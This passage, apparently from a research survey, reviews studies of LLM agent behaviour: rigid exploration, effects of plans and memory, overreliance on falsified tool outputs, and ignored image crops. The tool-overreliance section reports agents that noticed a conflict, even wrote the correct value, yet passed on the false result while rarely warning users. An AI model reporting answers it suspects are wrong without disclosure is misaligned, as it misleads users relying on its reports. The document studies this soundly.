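Even an agent with good judgment can end up with B. An agent that gave each peer 25 questions would estimate a 10-point gap with a standard error of about 14 points, so B would look at least as good as A roughly a quarter of the time. Using B throughout would also mean only five fewer correct answers in 50 on average. Better evidence of a fault is that agents stopped testing after a few rounds, when they knew almost nothing about either peer. In a second, more realistic set of experiments, Choi and colleagues told agents to balance testing peers against using the best one. These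 agents often did worse than agents that picked peers at random.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose 100 times between two equally good options, Planet X and Planet Y, which each rewarded 25% of visits. The models repeated this 200 times. They nearly always started with X, the planet named first in the instructions. At the lowest randomness setting, they made at least 80 of the 100 visits to the same planet in 90% to 97% of runs. After an unrewarded visit, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

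That rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards, because both planets were equally rewarding. In a second version, X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Y on 25%, and the best settings earned about 73 or 74 rewards, while always choosing X would earn 75. But X was again the planet the models tried first, so their habit helped them. None of the conditions made the first-named planet the worse one, which would have been a more telling test.

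To explain the choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model. After each visit, the value $V$ of the chosen planet moves towards the reward $r$, and the next choice depends on the difference in value:

$$V \leftarrow V + A(r - V), \qquad P(Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau (V_Y - V_X)}}.$$

The best fit had a low learning rate $A$ and a sensitivity $\tau$ of 5, the highest value allowed. The paper concludes that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

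The fitted model doesn't explain all of the rigidity, however. If a payout counts as 1, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time settles near 0.25. With the untried planet at zero and $\tau = 5$, the fitted model predicts a switch about 22% of the time, far more often than the language models switched. Something other than the payouts therefore seems to keep the choice in place. A long run of "Planet X" in the context may make another X the most likely continuation. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a tendency to repeat past choices to their model. They also limited each reply to a single token, so the language models couldn't write out any reasoning before choosing.

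### Testing whether a plan changed anything

A written plan could weaken the loop by setting the agent's priorities before the first result arrives. But an agent that follows its plan might have done the same things without one.

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) separated these possibilities on 160 tasks in online retail, airline bookings and everyday applications such as email. Each task had two useful things to look up, in either order, and two plans that differed only in the passage naming which to look up first. They ran the agent twice with each plan and once with no plan, then repeated the whole procedure with a second wording.

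Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent's measured lookup is A, with $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the two plans and $\varnothing$ for no plan. Switching the priority and removing the plan give two different effects:

$$D_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B), \qquad R_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing).$$

They are related by

$$D_A = R_A + \big[\,p_A(\varnothing) - p_A(P_B)\,\big].$$

On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan lowered the rate by 6 points, while switching the priority to B lowered it by almost 91. Removal had little effect because the plan matched Luna's default, so testing removal alone could make Luna seem to barely use its plan. Repeating an identical input changed the outcome only about 5% of the time, so chance can't explain the difference between these effects.

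The agent's default first lookup could depend simply on the order in which records were listed. For 40 tasks in which A and B were the first and last records in a customer's account, Li and colleagues reversed the list. Without a plan, Luna's rate of looking up A on the retail tasks fell from 96.7% to zero. Across three models and two kinds of task, the rate fell by 63 to 98 points. With a plan, the order hardly mattered, and switching the plan's stated priority still moved the choice by 97 to 100 points in both layouts.

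These plans were much closer to instructions than to an agent's own planning. The agents received them ready-made in a developer message, which models learn to obey, and the text stayed in the context throughout. Even without a plan, a single sentence that named the priority moved the choice by 87 to 100 points on the retail and airline tasks.

Using a plan to set the first lookup also didn't reliably improve the agents' work. Over 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan were between 19.4 points lower and 8.3 points higher than without one, and none of the differences on retail and airline tasks was clearly distinguishable from zero. Luna completed 80.0% of retail tasks with no plan, 77.8% when the plan put lookup A first and 75.6% when it put lookup B first. Large gains would have been surprising, since the researchers chose lookups that the agent could do in either order. Gemini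 3.8 Flash used about 50% more tokens on airline tasks when it had a plan, with almost no change in its success rate.

### How much depends on the first plan?

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *WebAnchor* that when agents research hard questions on the web, their first reasoning step has a disproportionate effect on their later steps. They call this first step the plan anchor, and they argue that ordinary reinforcement learning neglects it by spreading the reward for a correct answer evenly over the trajectory.

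*WebAnchor* trains agents in two stages. The first rewards the agent for the quality of its opening plan, judged against detailed criteria derived from the agent's own attempts and calibrated with human judgments. The second rewards success on the whole task, so that the agent learns to carry out the plan. Across models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, this method beat both ordinary training and training that concentrated on the first step alone. The largest model solved 46.0% of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, on the first attempt. The paper also reports that agents trained on planning and execution together were more accurate than agents trained on planning alone.

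Better results after training the first step show that it is worth training. They are weaker evidence of how strongly it constrains later steps, because an agent that learns to write better plans may also get better at judging search results. Swapping opening plans between runs on the same question, as in the paired plans of *The Default Trap*, would directly measure how much the plan constrains what follows.

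If the first plan matters so much, an agent might do best to revise it after every result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues tested this in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), using questions about databases and Wikipedia. One version of the agent chose each tool call after reading every earlier result. The other wrote out all its calls in advance and revised them only if a call failed.

Planning everything first was usually about as accurate and used roughly a third to half as many tokens. The table shows results for GrailQA, a set of database questions, and for a set that includes single and combined HotpotQA questions. A repeated call uses the same tool with identical arguments.

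| Questions and model | Accuracy: plan first | Accuracy: step by step | Runs with a repeated call: plan first | Runs with a repeated call: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5% | 72.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| GrailQA, GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| GrailQA, Qwen3-235B | 72.2% | 74.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| GrailQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57.2% | 60.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
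| HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini-3-Flash | 54.5% | 51.9% | 5.9% | 45.5% |

Some agents got stuck even though they read every result. In one run, Gemini searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the same query again. The version that planned ahead reworded the query and moved on to another part of the question. Otani and colleagues suggest that an agent rethinks its approach when it has to rewrite the whole remaining plan, while an agent that chooses only its next call can easily retry the last one.

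How often an agent repeats itself depends heavily on the model, and repetition doesn't always come with a large loss of accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated itself in almost 40% of its step-by-step runs on HotpotQA but was only about one point less accurate when working step by step. Qwen3 rarely repeated itself and was almost 10 points more accurate when working that way.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The agent that planned first reconsidered its plan only after a call returned an error or nothing usable. If the top search result were a false article, the call would still return normal text, so the agent would carry on with its plan. The questions were also well defined, and an agent can often guess the necessary steps for such questions in advance. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to be more useful in exploratory work, where the agent doesn't know what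 it will find.

### What happens when the plan drops out of the context

Developers who shorten an agent's context have to decide whether to keep its plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much an early plan still affects a model's internal state later in the task. Llama-3.1-70B did 80 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. Before its second action, the researchers asked it to write a plan. They then replayed the same trajectory with the request and the plan removed. If $\mathbf h_A$ and $\mathbf h_B$ are the hidden states with and without them, the contrast is

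$$1 - \cos(\mathbf h_A, \mathbf h_B).$$

The effect of keeping the plan in the context fell by about three quarters within one step. The contrast, averaged over 15 layers, was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 just before the second.

This doesn't mean that the model forgot its plan, because the replay without the plan still contained the thought and action that the agent produced after writing it. If the agent wrote "I'll look for the mug in the kitchen first" and then went to the kitchen, both histories contain that move, and perhaps the reason for it. Part of the plan's influence then comes through these later steps, so the original text adds less. The two histories also differ in length, which by itself can change the hidden states. In a small test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over the run instead of shrinking.

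A separate test measured success when the agent lost most of its history. With its full history in the context, the agent completed 56.7% of 150 runs. When the researchers kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, it completed 22.0%. It completed 20.7% when they also kept the plan, and 24.7% when they added reminders.

Restoring the plan didn't help, so its loss is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. The shortened context also lacked earlier actions and observations. An agent that can't see which cupboards it has already opened may search them again, however good its plan is. Mehta and Datta recommend preserving the broader state of the task, including its goal, constraints, important tool results and unfinished parts. They no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error, but a gap of almost 35 points is much larger than the differences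 between the shortened versions.

### Copying from past tasks

Some agents keep records of earlier tasks and retrieve the most similar ones when given a new task. This extends the feedback loop across tasks, because the agent's output on one task may become an example it reads during a later one.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how stored memories affect the outputs of three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one planned short routes for a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each retrieved one to four earlier tasks with their solutions. As the memory grew, the agents found closer matches for each new task, and their outputs resembled the retrieved ones more closely. The researchers call this experience-following. For the code, they measured resemblance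 with a plagiarism detector.

Similar questions often need similar code, so resemblance alone doesn't show that an agent copied. Xiong and colleagues also compared running averages, and two averages that both rise as the memory fills will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

A further experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. For each new task, the agent retrieved the same past examples, but with its stored routes replaced by correct ones. It did better at once, so errors in the examples must have been affecting its new routes. When the agent stored every route it produced, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, because flawed routes became examples for further flawed routes.

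The choice of which solutions to keep therefore made a large difference. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
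| Solutions that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

An agent can benefit from following past experience when that experience is good, and the last row shows how much. But the filter in that row was ideal because the researchers already had the answers. A deployed agent would need a person or some other reliable check. With a language model as the judge, the driving agent did worse than if it had stored nothing new.

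Whether deleting bad records helps also depends on how results are judged. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, the deletions raised the medical agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the deletions lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Deleting a mistaken memory may not remove the error if the agent also writes general rules from its experience. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that slow services always need a bigger cache, follows this rule on the next three services and stores a record of what it did. If a developer then deletes the rule, the agent may infer it again from the three records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

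They used three models to compare several designs on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The averages below weight the nine combinations of task and model equally.

| What the agent could retrieve | Average success |
|---|---|
| No past experience | 40.6% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from them | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

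Every kind of memory in the table was better on average than none, despite the paper's title. The title does fit the effect of adding rules to records, which lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. Errors in the rules may be one reason. Another may be that records and rules shared a fixed retrieval budget, so each retrieved rule could take the place of a useful record.

The best design also had a component that used past outcomes to decide what kind of guidance to write, or whether to write any, so we can't credit all of its advantage to discarding the guidance. Wang and colleagues' evidence that errors reproduce consists of associations between earlier rules and later ones, which could also arise if the same model draws the same wrong lesson twice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could plant a false rule in some memories, delete it after a few tasks, and compare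 how often it returns with how often it appears in memories that never contained it.

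## When a tool's output replaces the model's reasoning, and when it is ignored

Agents that copy past solutions or follow tool outputs do well if those solutions or outputs are right. An agent can rely on its tools too much, by accepting a wrong result or using a calculation in place of an argument, or too little, by requesting information and then answering as if it had received none.

### Checking cases instead of proving

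A tool can weaken a model's reasoning even when the tool works correctly. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on competition mathematics problems, with and without a code interpreter that runs Python programs the model writes. The 1,000 test problems came from PYMATH, their collection of 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged code to be helpful but not enough for a full solution.

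One problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, then wrote a program to try every pairing for a range of starting numbers. It found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions." That conclusion is correct, but the search could not prove it because it did not check numbers beyond its range.

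The missing argument is short. If the smallest number is $n$, the two products being added come to at least

$$n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2) = 2n^2+6n+2,$$

while the third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5) = n^2+9n+20$. The two sides can be equal only if $n^2-3n-18 \le 0$, which means $n \le 6$. With that bound, a program that checks six starting numbers completes a proof.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this habit tool-induced myopia. To detect it, they took problems with correct final answers and had GPT-5 compare a solution written with code to one written without, then choose the one with fewer errors. GPT-5 also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and a smaller model graded the individual steps.

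| Model | Accuracy: no code | Accuracy: with code | GPT-5 preferred the solution with code | Steps missing: no code | Steps missing: with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
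| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 52.8% |

Average accuracy rose by 5.5 points with code, while the average score from the step grader fell from 76.7% to 71.1%. The loss of reasoning quality is modest, and it doesn't appear in GPT-5's preferences for o4-mini or Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy rose most. Some of the loss may come from the mix of problems, because a model with code solves problems that it otherwise couldn't, and if the reasoning scores include those, they cover harder material. Harder problems could also explain some of the decline in reasoning as the number of tool calls rose, since they probably take more calls.

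Two of the researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found the fault in 54.3% of them. The share among all solutions is probably much lower, because they chose these for their poor reasoning scores on the automatic measures.

Whether the habit is a fault depends on what the user needs. A wide search is a sensible use of the tool when the user wants only the number, but not when they want a proof or when the pattern breaks just beyond the range of the search.

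Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a one-sentence instruction to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5, as judge, picked the resulting solutions over the ordinary ones with code in 52.7% of pairs, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the level without any tool. The second was training on pairs of solutions with the same results, in which the better one worked through the reasoning and the worse one relied on code. GPT-5 picked the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of pairs, the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy was 27.6%. However, the step grader scored both remedies about three points below the untreated model.

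### Accepting a wrong result

A tool's output may also contradict what the model learned in training. Earlier research on such conflicts, including *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), put the conflicting passage straight into the model's prompt. An agent can also respond to a conflict by searching again or running a different program.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools and deliberately falsified what the tools returned. For web search, they rewrote results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. For a second model that summarises documents, they replaced one main claim with a false one. For a code executor, they changed every number $o$ that a program printed to

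$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot \Big(1+\frac{p}{100}\Big)^{d},$$

where $p$ sets the size of the error, $d$ is 1 or $-1$ and makes the number larger or smaller, and $s$ is 1 or $-1$ and keeps or flips its sign. With $p=50$, a true result of 200 becomes 300 or about 133, with either sign. The table averages over the 14 models and covers plausible falsehoods, which for the executor means $p$ between 1 and 100.

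| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it on items the model gets right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted the false answer about half the time on a smaller set of search questions. On questions they could answer without searching, they adopted it 33% to 40% of the time.

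An agent that accepts most of its tool's outputs may still be using good judgment. Suppose the agent alone is right with probability $q$ and its tool with probability $t$. Always taking the tool's answer changes the agent's accuracy by $t-q$. On the arithmetic problems $q$ averaged 85.3%, so always trusting the executor improves accuracy as long as it is wrong less than about 15% of the time, and a real executor almost never prints a wrong number. An agent also has good reason to believe a search result over its memory when a fact, such as who holds an office, could have changed since the model's training.

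That defence fails when the output can't be right. Agents repeated an answer of the wrong kind, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. They also adopted 24.5% of the executor's wrong answers that were at least double or at most half the true number.

Agents often notice a problem with a tool's output and use it anyway. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning is visible mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false number, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that passed on false search results or numbers warned the user. For the two Qwen models, at least, the error often occurs after detection, when the agent decides which value to report.

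Agents adopted wrong tool results less often when they were told to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Averaged over six models, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption for search further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on genuine search results by about three points.

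A small experiment suggests that compulsory checking works much better than optional checking. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) falsified one tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems. When the tool results were correct, every answer that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 submitted was right. With one false result, Haiku got 21 of 29 right and Sonnet got 22 of 27. When the software made them review their work after the first submission, both models got every problem right. When they could choose whether to call a checking tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, and they called the tool in only 26 of 109 runs. They were right in 25 of those 26, though they may have called it mainly when the error was easy to see.

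The perfect scores are partly due to the test's design. Only one tool call per problem returned a wrong value, so an agent that repeated the call got the correct one, as happened in 11 of the 55 reviewed runs. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool. When the tool returned 88/5 for $2x^2-2$ at $x=3$, Sonnet worked out the correct value, 16, and then ran the tool again. An agent that can't do the calculation itself can't check the tool's output this way. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, accepted a tool's assessment of a spatially impossible situation. Models that can't reason well about space have little basis for challenging such an assessment.

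### Images that barely change the answer

Some agents make the opposite mistake with a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, all built to use such crops. It tested each model with the tool, without it, and with every requested crop replaced by one of the same shape from a random place in the picture. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details.

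| Model | Tool calls per question | No tool | Tool | Random crops | Random crops, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.0 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 0.9 | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Thyme | 0.1 | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.1 | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.1 | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 2.1 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

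A model may give the same answer when its crops are replaced with random ones for several reasons. Thyme hardly ever called the tool, so there was almost nothing to replace. DeepEyes called it once per question and scored the same with the right crop, the wrong crop or none, apparently because the original picture, which was still in its context, was enough. In one test, DeepEyes guessed that a glove was rubber, asked to zoom in, received an image of random pixels, and wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material", which the image couldn't have confirmed.

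The steep falls in the last three rows don't show healthy reliance either, because these models often noticed that the crop was wrong and asked again, until many reached the limit of 12 calls without answering. The last column shows scores when the models had to answer at the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored only 73.0%, compared with 84.2% without the tool. An agent that ignored useless crops would score about the same as it does without the tool, so the 11-point gap suggests that the irrelevant images, or the long series of failed requests, themselves lowered the score. Without the forced answer, this model scored higher with entirely black images (61.8%) than with random crops (30.4%). In one example it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture.

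For the third intervention, Wang and colleagues kept everything up to and including one tool call unchanged and replaced only the image it returned. They then read off the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The contribution of the image is

$$\text{VEG} = g_{\text{real crop}} - g_{\text{random crop}},$$

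which they call visual evidence gain. For DeepEyes, $g$ rose by 0.412 on average after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, so the image's content accounts for only 0.053. Most of the gain in confidence came with the act of calling the tool, whatever the tool returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the effect came from the content.

Wang and colleagues also sort runs into types. Their label "calling without looking" can mislead because it includes every run in which the model already strongly favoured the correct option before its first call. Such a call may be wasteful, or it may be a reasonable check that confirms the answer, but neither means that the model ignored the image. The label covers 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, even though Qwen's answers depend heavily on what the calls return.

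### The value of a tool call

A count of how often agents follow their tools can't say whether they should. For that, researchers need the value of the call, which is the outcome with the call minus the outcome without it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, use this as a training signal for agents that work on images with code. They make the model answer just before the call ($a_1$) and again once it has read and reasoned about the result ($a_2$), and compute

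$$\Delta = r(a_2) - r(a_1),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer, $-1$ for a wrong one and 0 for none.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a harmful tool call. When asked which animal first orbited the Earth, all 14 of their models correctly answer Laika without a tool, but several answer Albert II after reading falsified search results. For those models $r$ goes from 1 to $-1$, so the search is worth $-2$. A model that read the same results and still answered Laika would score zero, so ignoring the tool is better here. Genuine output can also do harm. Feng and colleagues show an example in which a genuine crop changes a right answer to a wrong one.

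A value of zero can mean that the answer was right both before and after the call, or wrong both times. Feng and colleagues treat these cases differently in training. If the model was already right, they give the call no credit for the correct answer, which discourages needless calls. If the answer was wrong before and after, they don't penalize the call, because trying a tool on a hard question is reasonable. If the call turned a right answer wrong, they penalize the code and the reasoning that followed, but not the earlier reasoning.

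The difference covers everything after the first answer, including the extra reasoning, so a useless crop would look valuable if the model corrected itself just by thinking longer. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing real crops with random ones, but their comparison does not test whether the agent should have made the call.

### What separates the two failures

The form of the output seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false numbers in different ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. For search results, adoption was instead two points higher when the user supplied the content. The comparison also changed whether the agent had a tool, and a model without one may be more inclined to do the calculation itself. An agent can also copy a printed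 number as its answer, but it has to interpret an image crop, which might make the crop easier to ignore. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* found that agents that had to look up long simulator results in a saved file computed the correct value about as often as agents with the results in their context, but gave it as their answer less often.

A model is somewhat less influenced by a tool's output when it is already confident of the answer. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted outputs less often when these concerned facts that never change or papers published before the models' training ended, which the models are more likely to know. In the picture tests, a returned image had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B when the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and a large effect (0.55 on average) when it didn't. But being able to solve a problem protects a model less than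 these results suggest. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided and still adopted false results on 49% to 60% of the ones they could solve.

The best evidence that training affects whether a model relies on a tool's output comes from comparing DeepEyes with Mini-o3. Both were trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both receive image crops from their tools, and without the tool they score within a point of each other on V*. Replacing those crops with random ones left DeepEyes's accuracy unchanged but cut Mini-o3's by 64 points. Since the starting model and the form of the output are the same, the difference must come from their training or from their instructions and randomness settings, which also differ.

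Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because it gives the same reward for a useful call and an empty one. They offer this as a hypothesis about visual tools in general, and it doesn't explain why these two models differ. Feng and colleagues found some support for it. When they rewarded the sum of the two answers' scores instead of the difference, their agent's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. Training agents to resist false results has proved harder. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on three models, and the largest reduction in adoption of false search results was 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%.

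## How retrieved papers narrow the research ideas a model proposes

A request for new research ideas has no single right answer, so the effect of what a model has read shows mainly in the range of ideas it proposes. Wang and colleagues measured this range for 15 machine learning topics. They gave each model a topic and either eight papers or none. A separate program chose the papers, so their effect is not mixed with that of an agent's own search decisions.

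The papers all date from January to July 2026, and the models received only their titles and abstracts. For each topic and each way of choosing papers, the program put together ten sets of eight papers. A model then wrote five ideas from each set, each in a separate call so that no idea could influence another. For comparison, it also wrote 50 ideas from the topic alone. Ten open-weight models produced 45,000 ideas in total. The main results come from the 18,000 ideas written by four models released in 2025, before the papers appeared.

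### One set of papers or many

The program chose papers by five methods. Two drew eight papers at random from a topic's top 100, ranked either by similarity to the topic or by number of citations. A third combined similarity, shared technical terms and co-citation, where later papers tend to cite two papers together. The other two started from a core paper and either added the papers it cites or followed chains of citations backwards and forwards in time.

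For all five methods of choosing papers, ideas written from the same eight papers were less varied than ideas written without papers. The average distance between the ideas' embeddings was 5.6% to 17.9% smaller. But when Wang and colleagues pooled the ideas from all ten sets of papers, four of the methods produced 10.2% to 18.1% more variety than using no papers, while citation chains produced 0.8% less.

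An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model writes six ideas for making language models admit uncertainty. Without papers, it proposes three ways to get a confidence score from a language model and three ways to compare several of its answers. Of the 15 possible pairs of ideas, 9 (60%) combine different approaches. Now suppose the model writes two ideas from each of three sets of papers. From papers on medical triage, it proposes two ways to pass hard questions to a person. From papers on weather forecasting, it proposes two ways to train a language model with a forecasting score, and from papers on search engines, two ways to have it look up a source first. The two ideas from each set share an approach, but 12 of the 15 pairs in the whole collection (80%) combine different ones.

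In the real experiment, 50 ideas form 1,225 pairs. Only 100 of these pairs come from the same set, so

$$D_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{100\,D_{\text{same}} + 1125\,D_{\text{different}}}{1225} \approx 0.08\,D_{\text{same}} + 0.92\,D_{\text{different}}.$$

The pooled figure therefore depends almost entirely on how much the ideas change from one set to another. Citation chains produced the most similar sets, which helps to explain their poor result. The average distance between the centres of two sets was 0.046 for citation chains and 0.066 to 0.115 for the other methods. After controlling for topic and method, the distance between sets had a correlation of 0.50 with the variety of ideas.

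Someone who gives a model eight papers often wants ideas that build on them, so narrowing isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when the papers are only a sample of a field and the user takes the ideas as a survey of what is possible. With the two random-draw methods, chance decided which of the top 100 papers a model was given, and so partly decided the direction of its ideas.

A user who judges ideas one at a time would probably not notice the narrowing. On a ten-point scale, a judge model gave the ideas an average quality of 5.83 without papers and between 5.72 and 5.91 with them. The papers made ideas look slightly more significant and less feasible. In reinforcement learning, all five methods raised variety and lowered quality, while for applications in the natural and cognitive sciences, all five did the opposite.

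### A few papers do most of the work

Wang and colleagues measured each paper's influence with their attribution score, which is how much the model's predictions for a finished idea change when that paper is missing. They scored the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan separately, and called the highest-scoring paper for each part its leading paper. In 79.3% of ideas, the four parts had at most two leading papers among the eight, and in 39.5% the same paper led all four.

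If every part drew its leading paper independently and at random, at most two papers would lead in

$$\frac{8 + 28 \times 14}{8^4} = \frac{400}{4096} \approx 9.8\%$$

of ideas. Some excess over this is natural, because the parts of a coherent idea belong together. A paper can also lead by a tiny margin, so the count of leading papers overstates the concentration in some ideas.

For example, Gemma 4 proposed one set of five ideas from a list of eight papers. The first paper, *LangFlow*, presents a language model that writes by gradually refining noise. The second, *TraceRouter*, blocks harmful content by cutting pathways inside a model. One of the five ideas was to cut such pathways in a model like LangFlow. *TraceRouter* led this proposal's core idea and approach, with 68% and 60% of the attribution, and *LangFlow* led its motivation and validation. Combining one paper's method with another's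 setting is ordinary in research, but the first two papers in the list led the core ideas of all five proposals, *TraceRouter* in four and *LangFlow* in the other.

Position in the list had a large effect on attribution. After Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers, the first one shown still received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5%, and no other position got more than 16.4%. Because the order was random, better papers being listed first can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from measuring attribution by deleting papers, since removing the first paper also puts a new one at the top. But that would still mean the top position matters, which is hard to justify when the order is random.

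Doubling the length of a title and abstract was associated with 4.6 points more attribution. This might be sensible, since a longer abstract gives the model more to work with. Relevance to the topic had no clear link of its own to attribution, but nearly all the papers were included because they were relevant, so such a link would be hard to detect.

Two ideas from the same set also shared the leading paper for a given part in 38.7% to 43.2% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Those ideas normally came from the same ordered list of papers, so a tendency to rely on the first paper would produce some of this repetition regardless of what that paper contained.

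Groups of 20 ideas with more varied attribution were also more varied in content, with a correlation of 0.70. But the attribution scores come from the finished ideas, so ideas that differ for any reason will tend to have different scores. The correlation therefore does not show that making a model draw on different papers would make its ideas more varied. In a related test, Wang and colleagues asked models to name their sources while writing. The average number of leading papers per idea rose from 1.75 to 2.01, but the ideas became about 10% more alike. Neither change was statistically significant over the five topics. A direct test would move a different paper to the top for each idea and see whether the ideas became more varied.

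### Newer models, and models that reason first

The advantage of pooling over many sets shrank when Wang and colleagues moved from the 2025 models to their 2026 successors in the same four families. Variety without papers rose by 0.027 on the distance scale, while variety with papers hardly changed. Averaged over all five methods, the effect of retrieval on variety went from +0.015 to -0.015. Most of the change came from Qwen and GLM, and Nemotron moved slightly the other way. The decline wasn't a steady trend, since in the two families with 2024 models the advantage had grown before it disappeared. One possible cause is that some newer models were trained on the papers or the concepts in them.

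Retrieval's effect on quality moved in the opposite direction, from −0.17 to +0.08 points. Scores fell by 0.34 points without papers and by only 0.09 with them, so the papers seem to have limited a decline in quality rather than improved on the earlier ideas.

Results from three small closed models are more favourable to pooling. The table shows the average distance between two ideas from the same set and between any two ideas in the pool.

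| How the papers were chosen | GPT-5.6 Luna: same set | GPT-5.6 Luna: pooled | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: same set | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: pooled | Claude Haiku 4.5: same set | Claude Haiku 4.5: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
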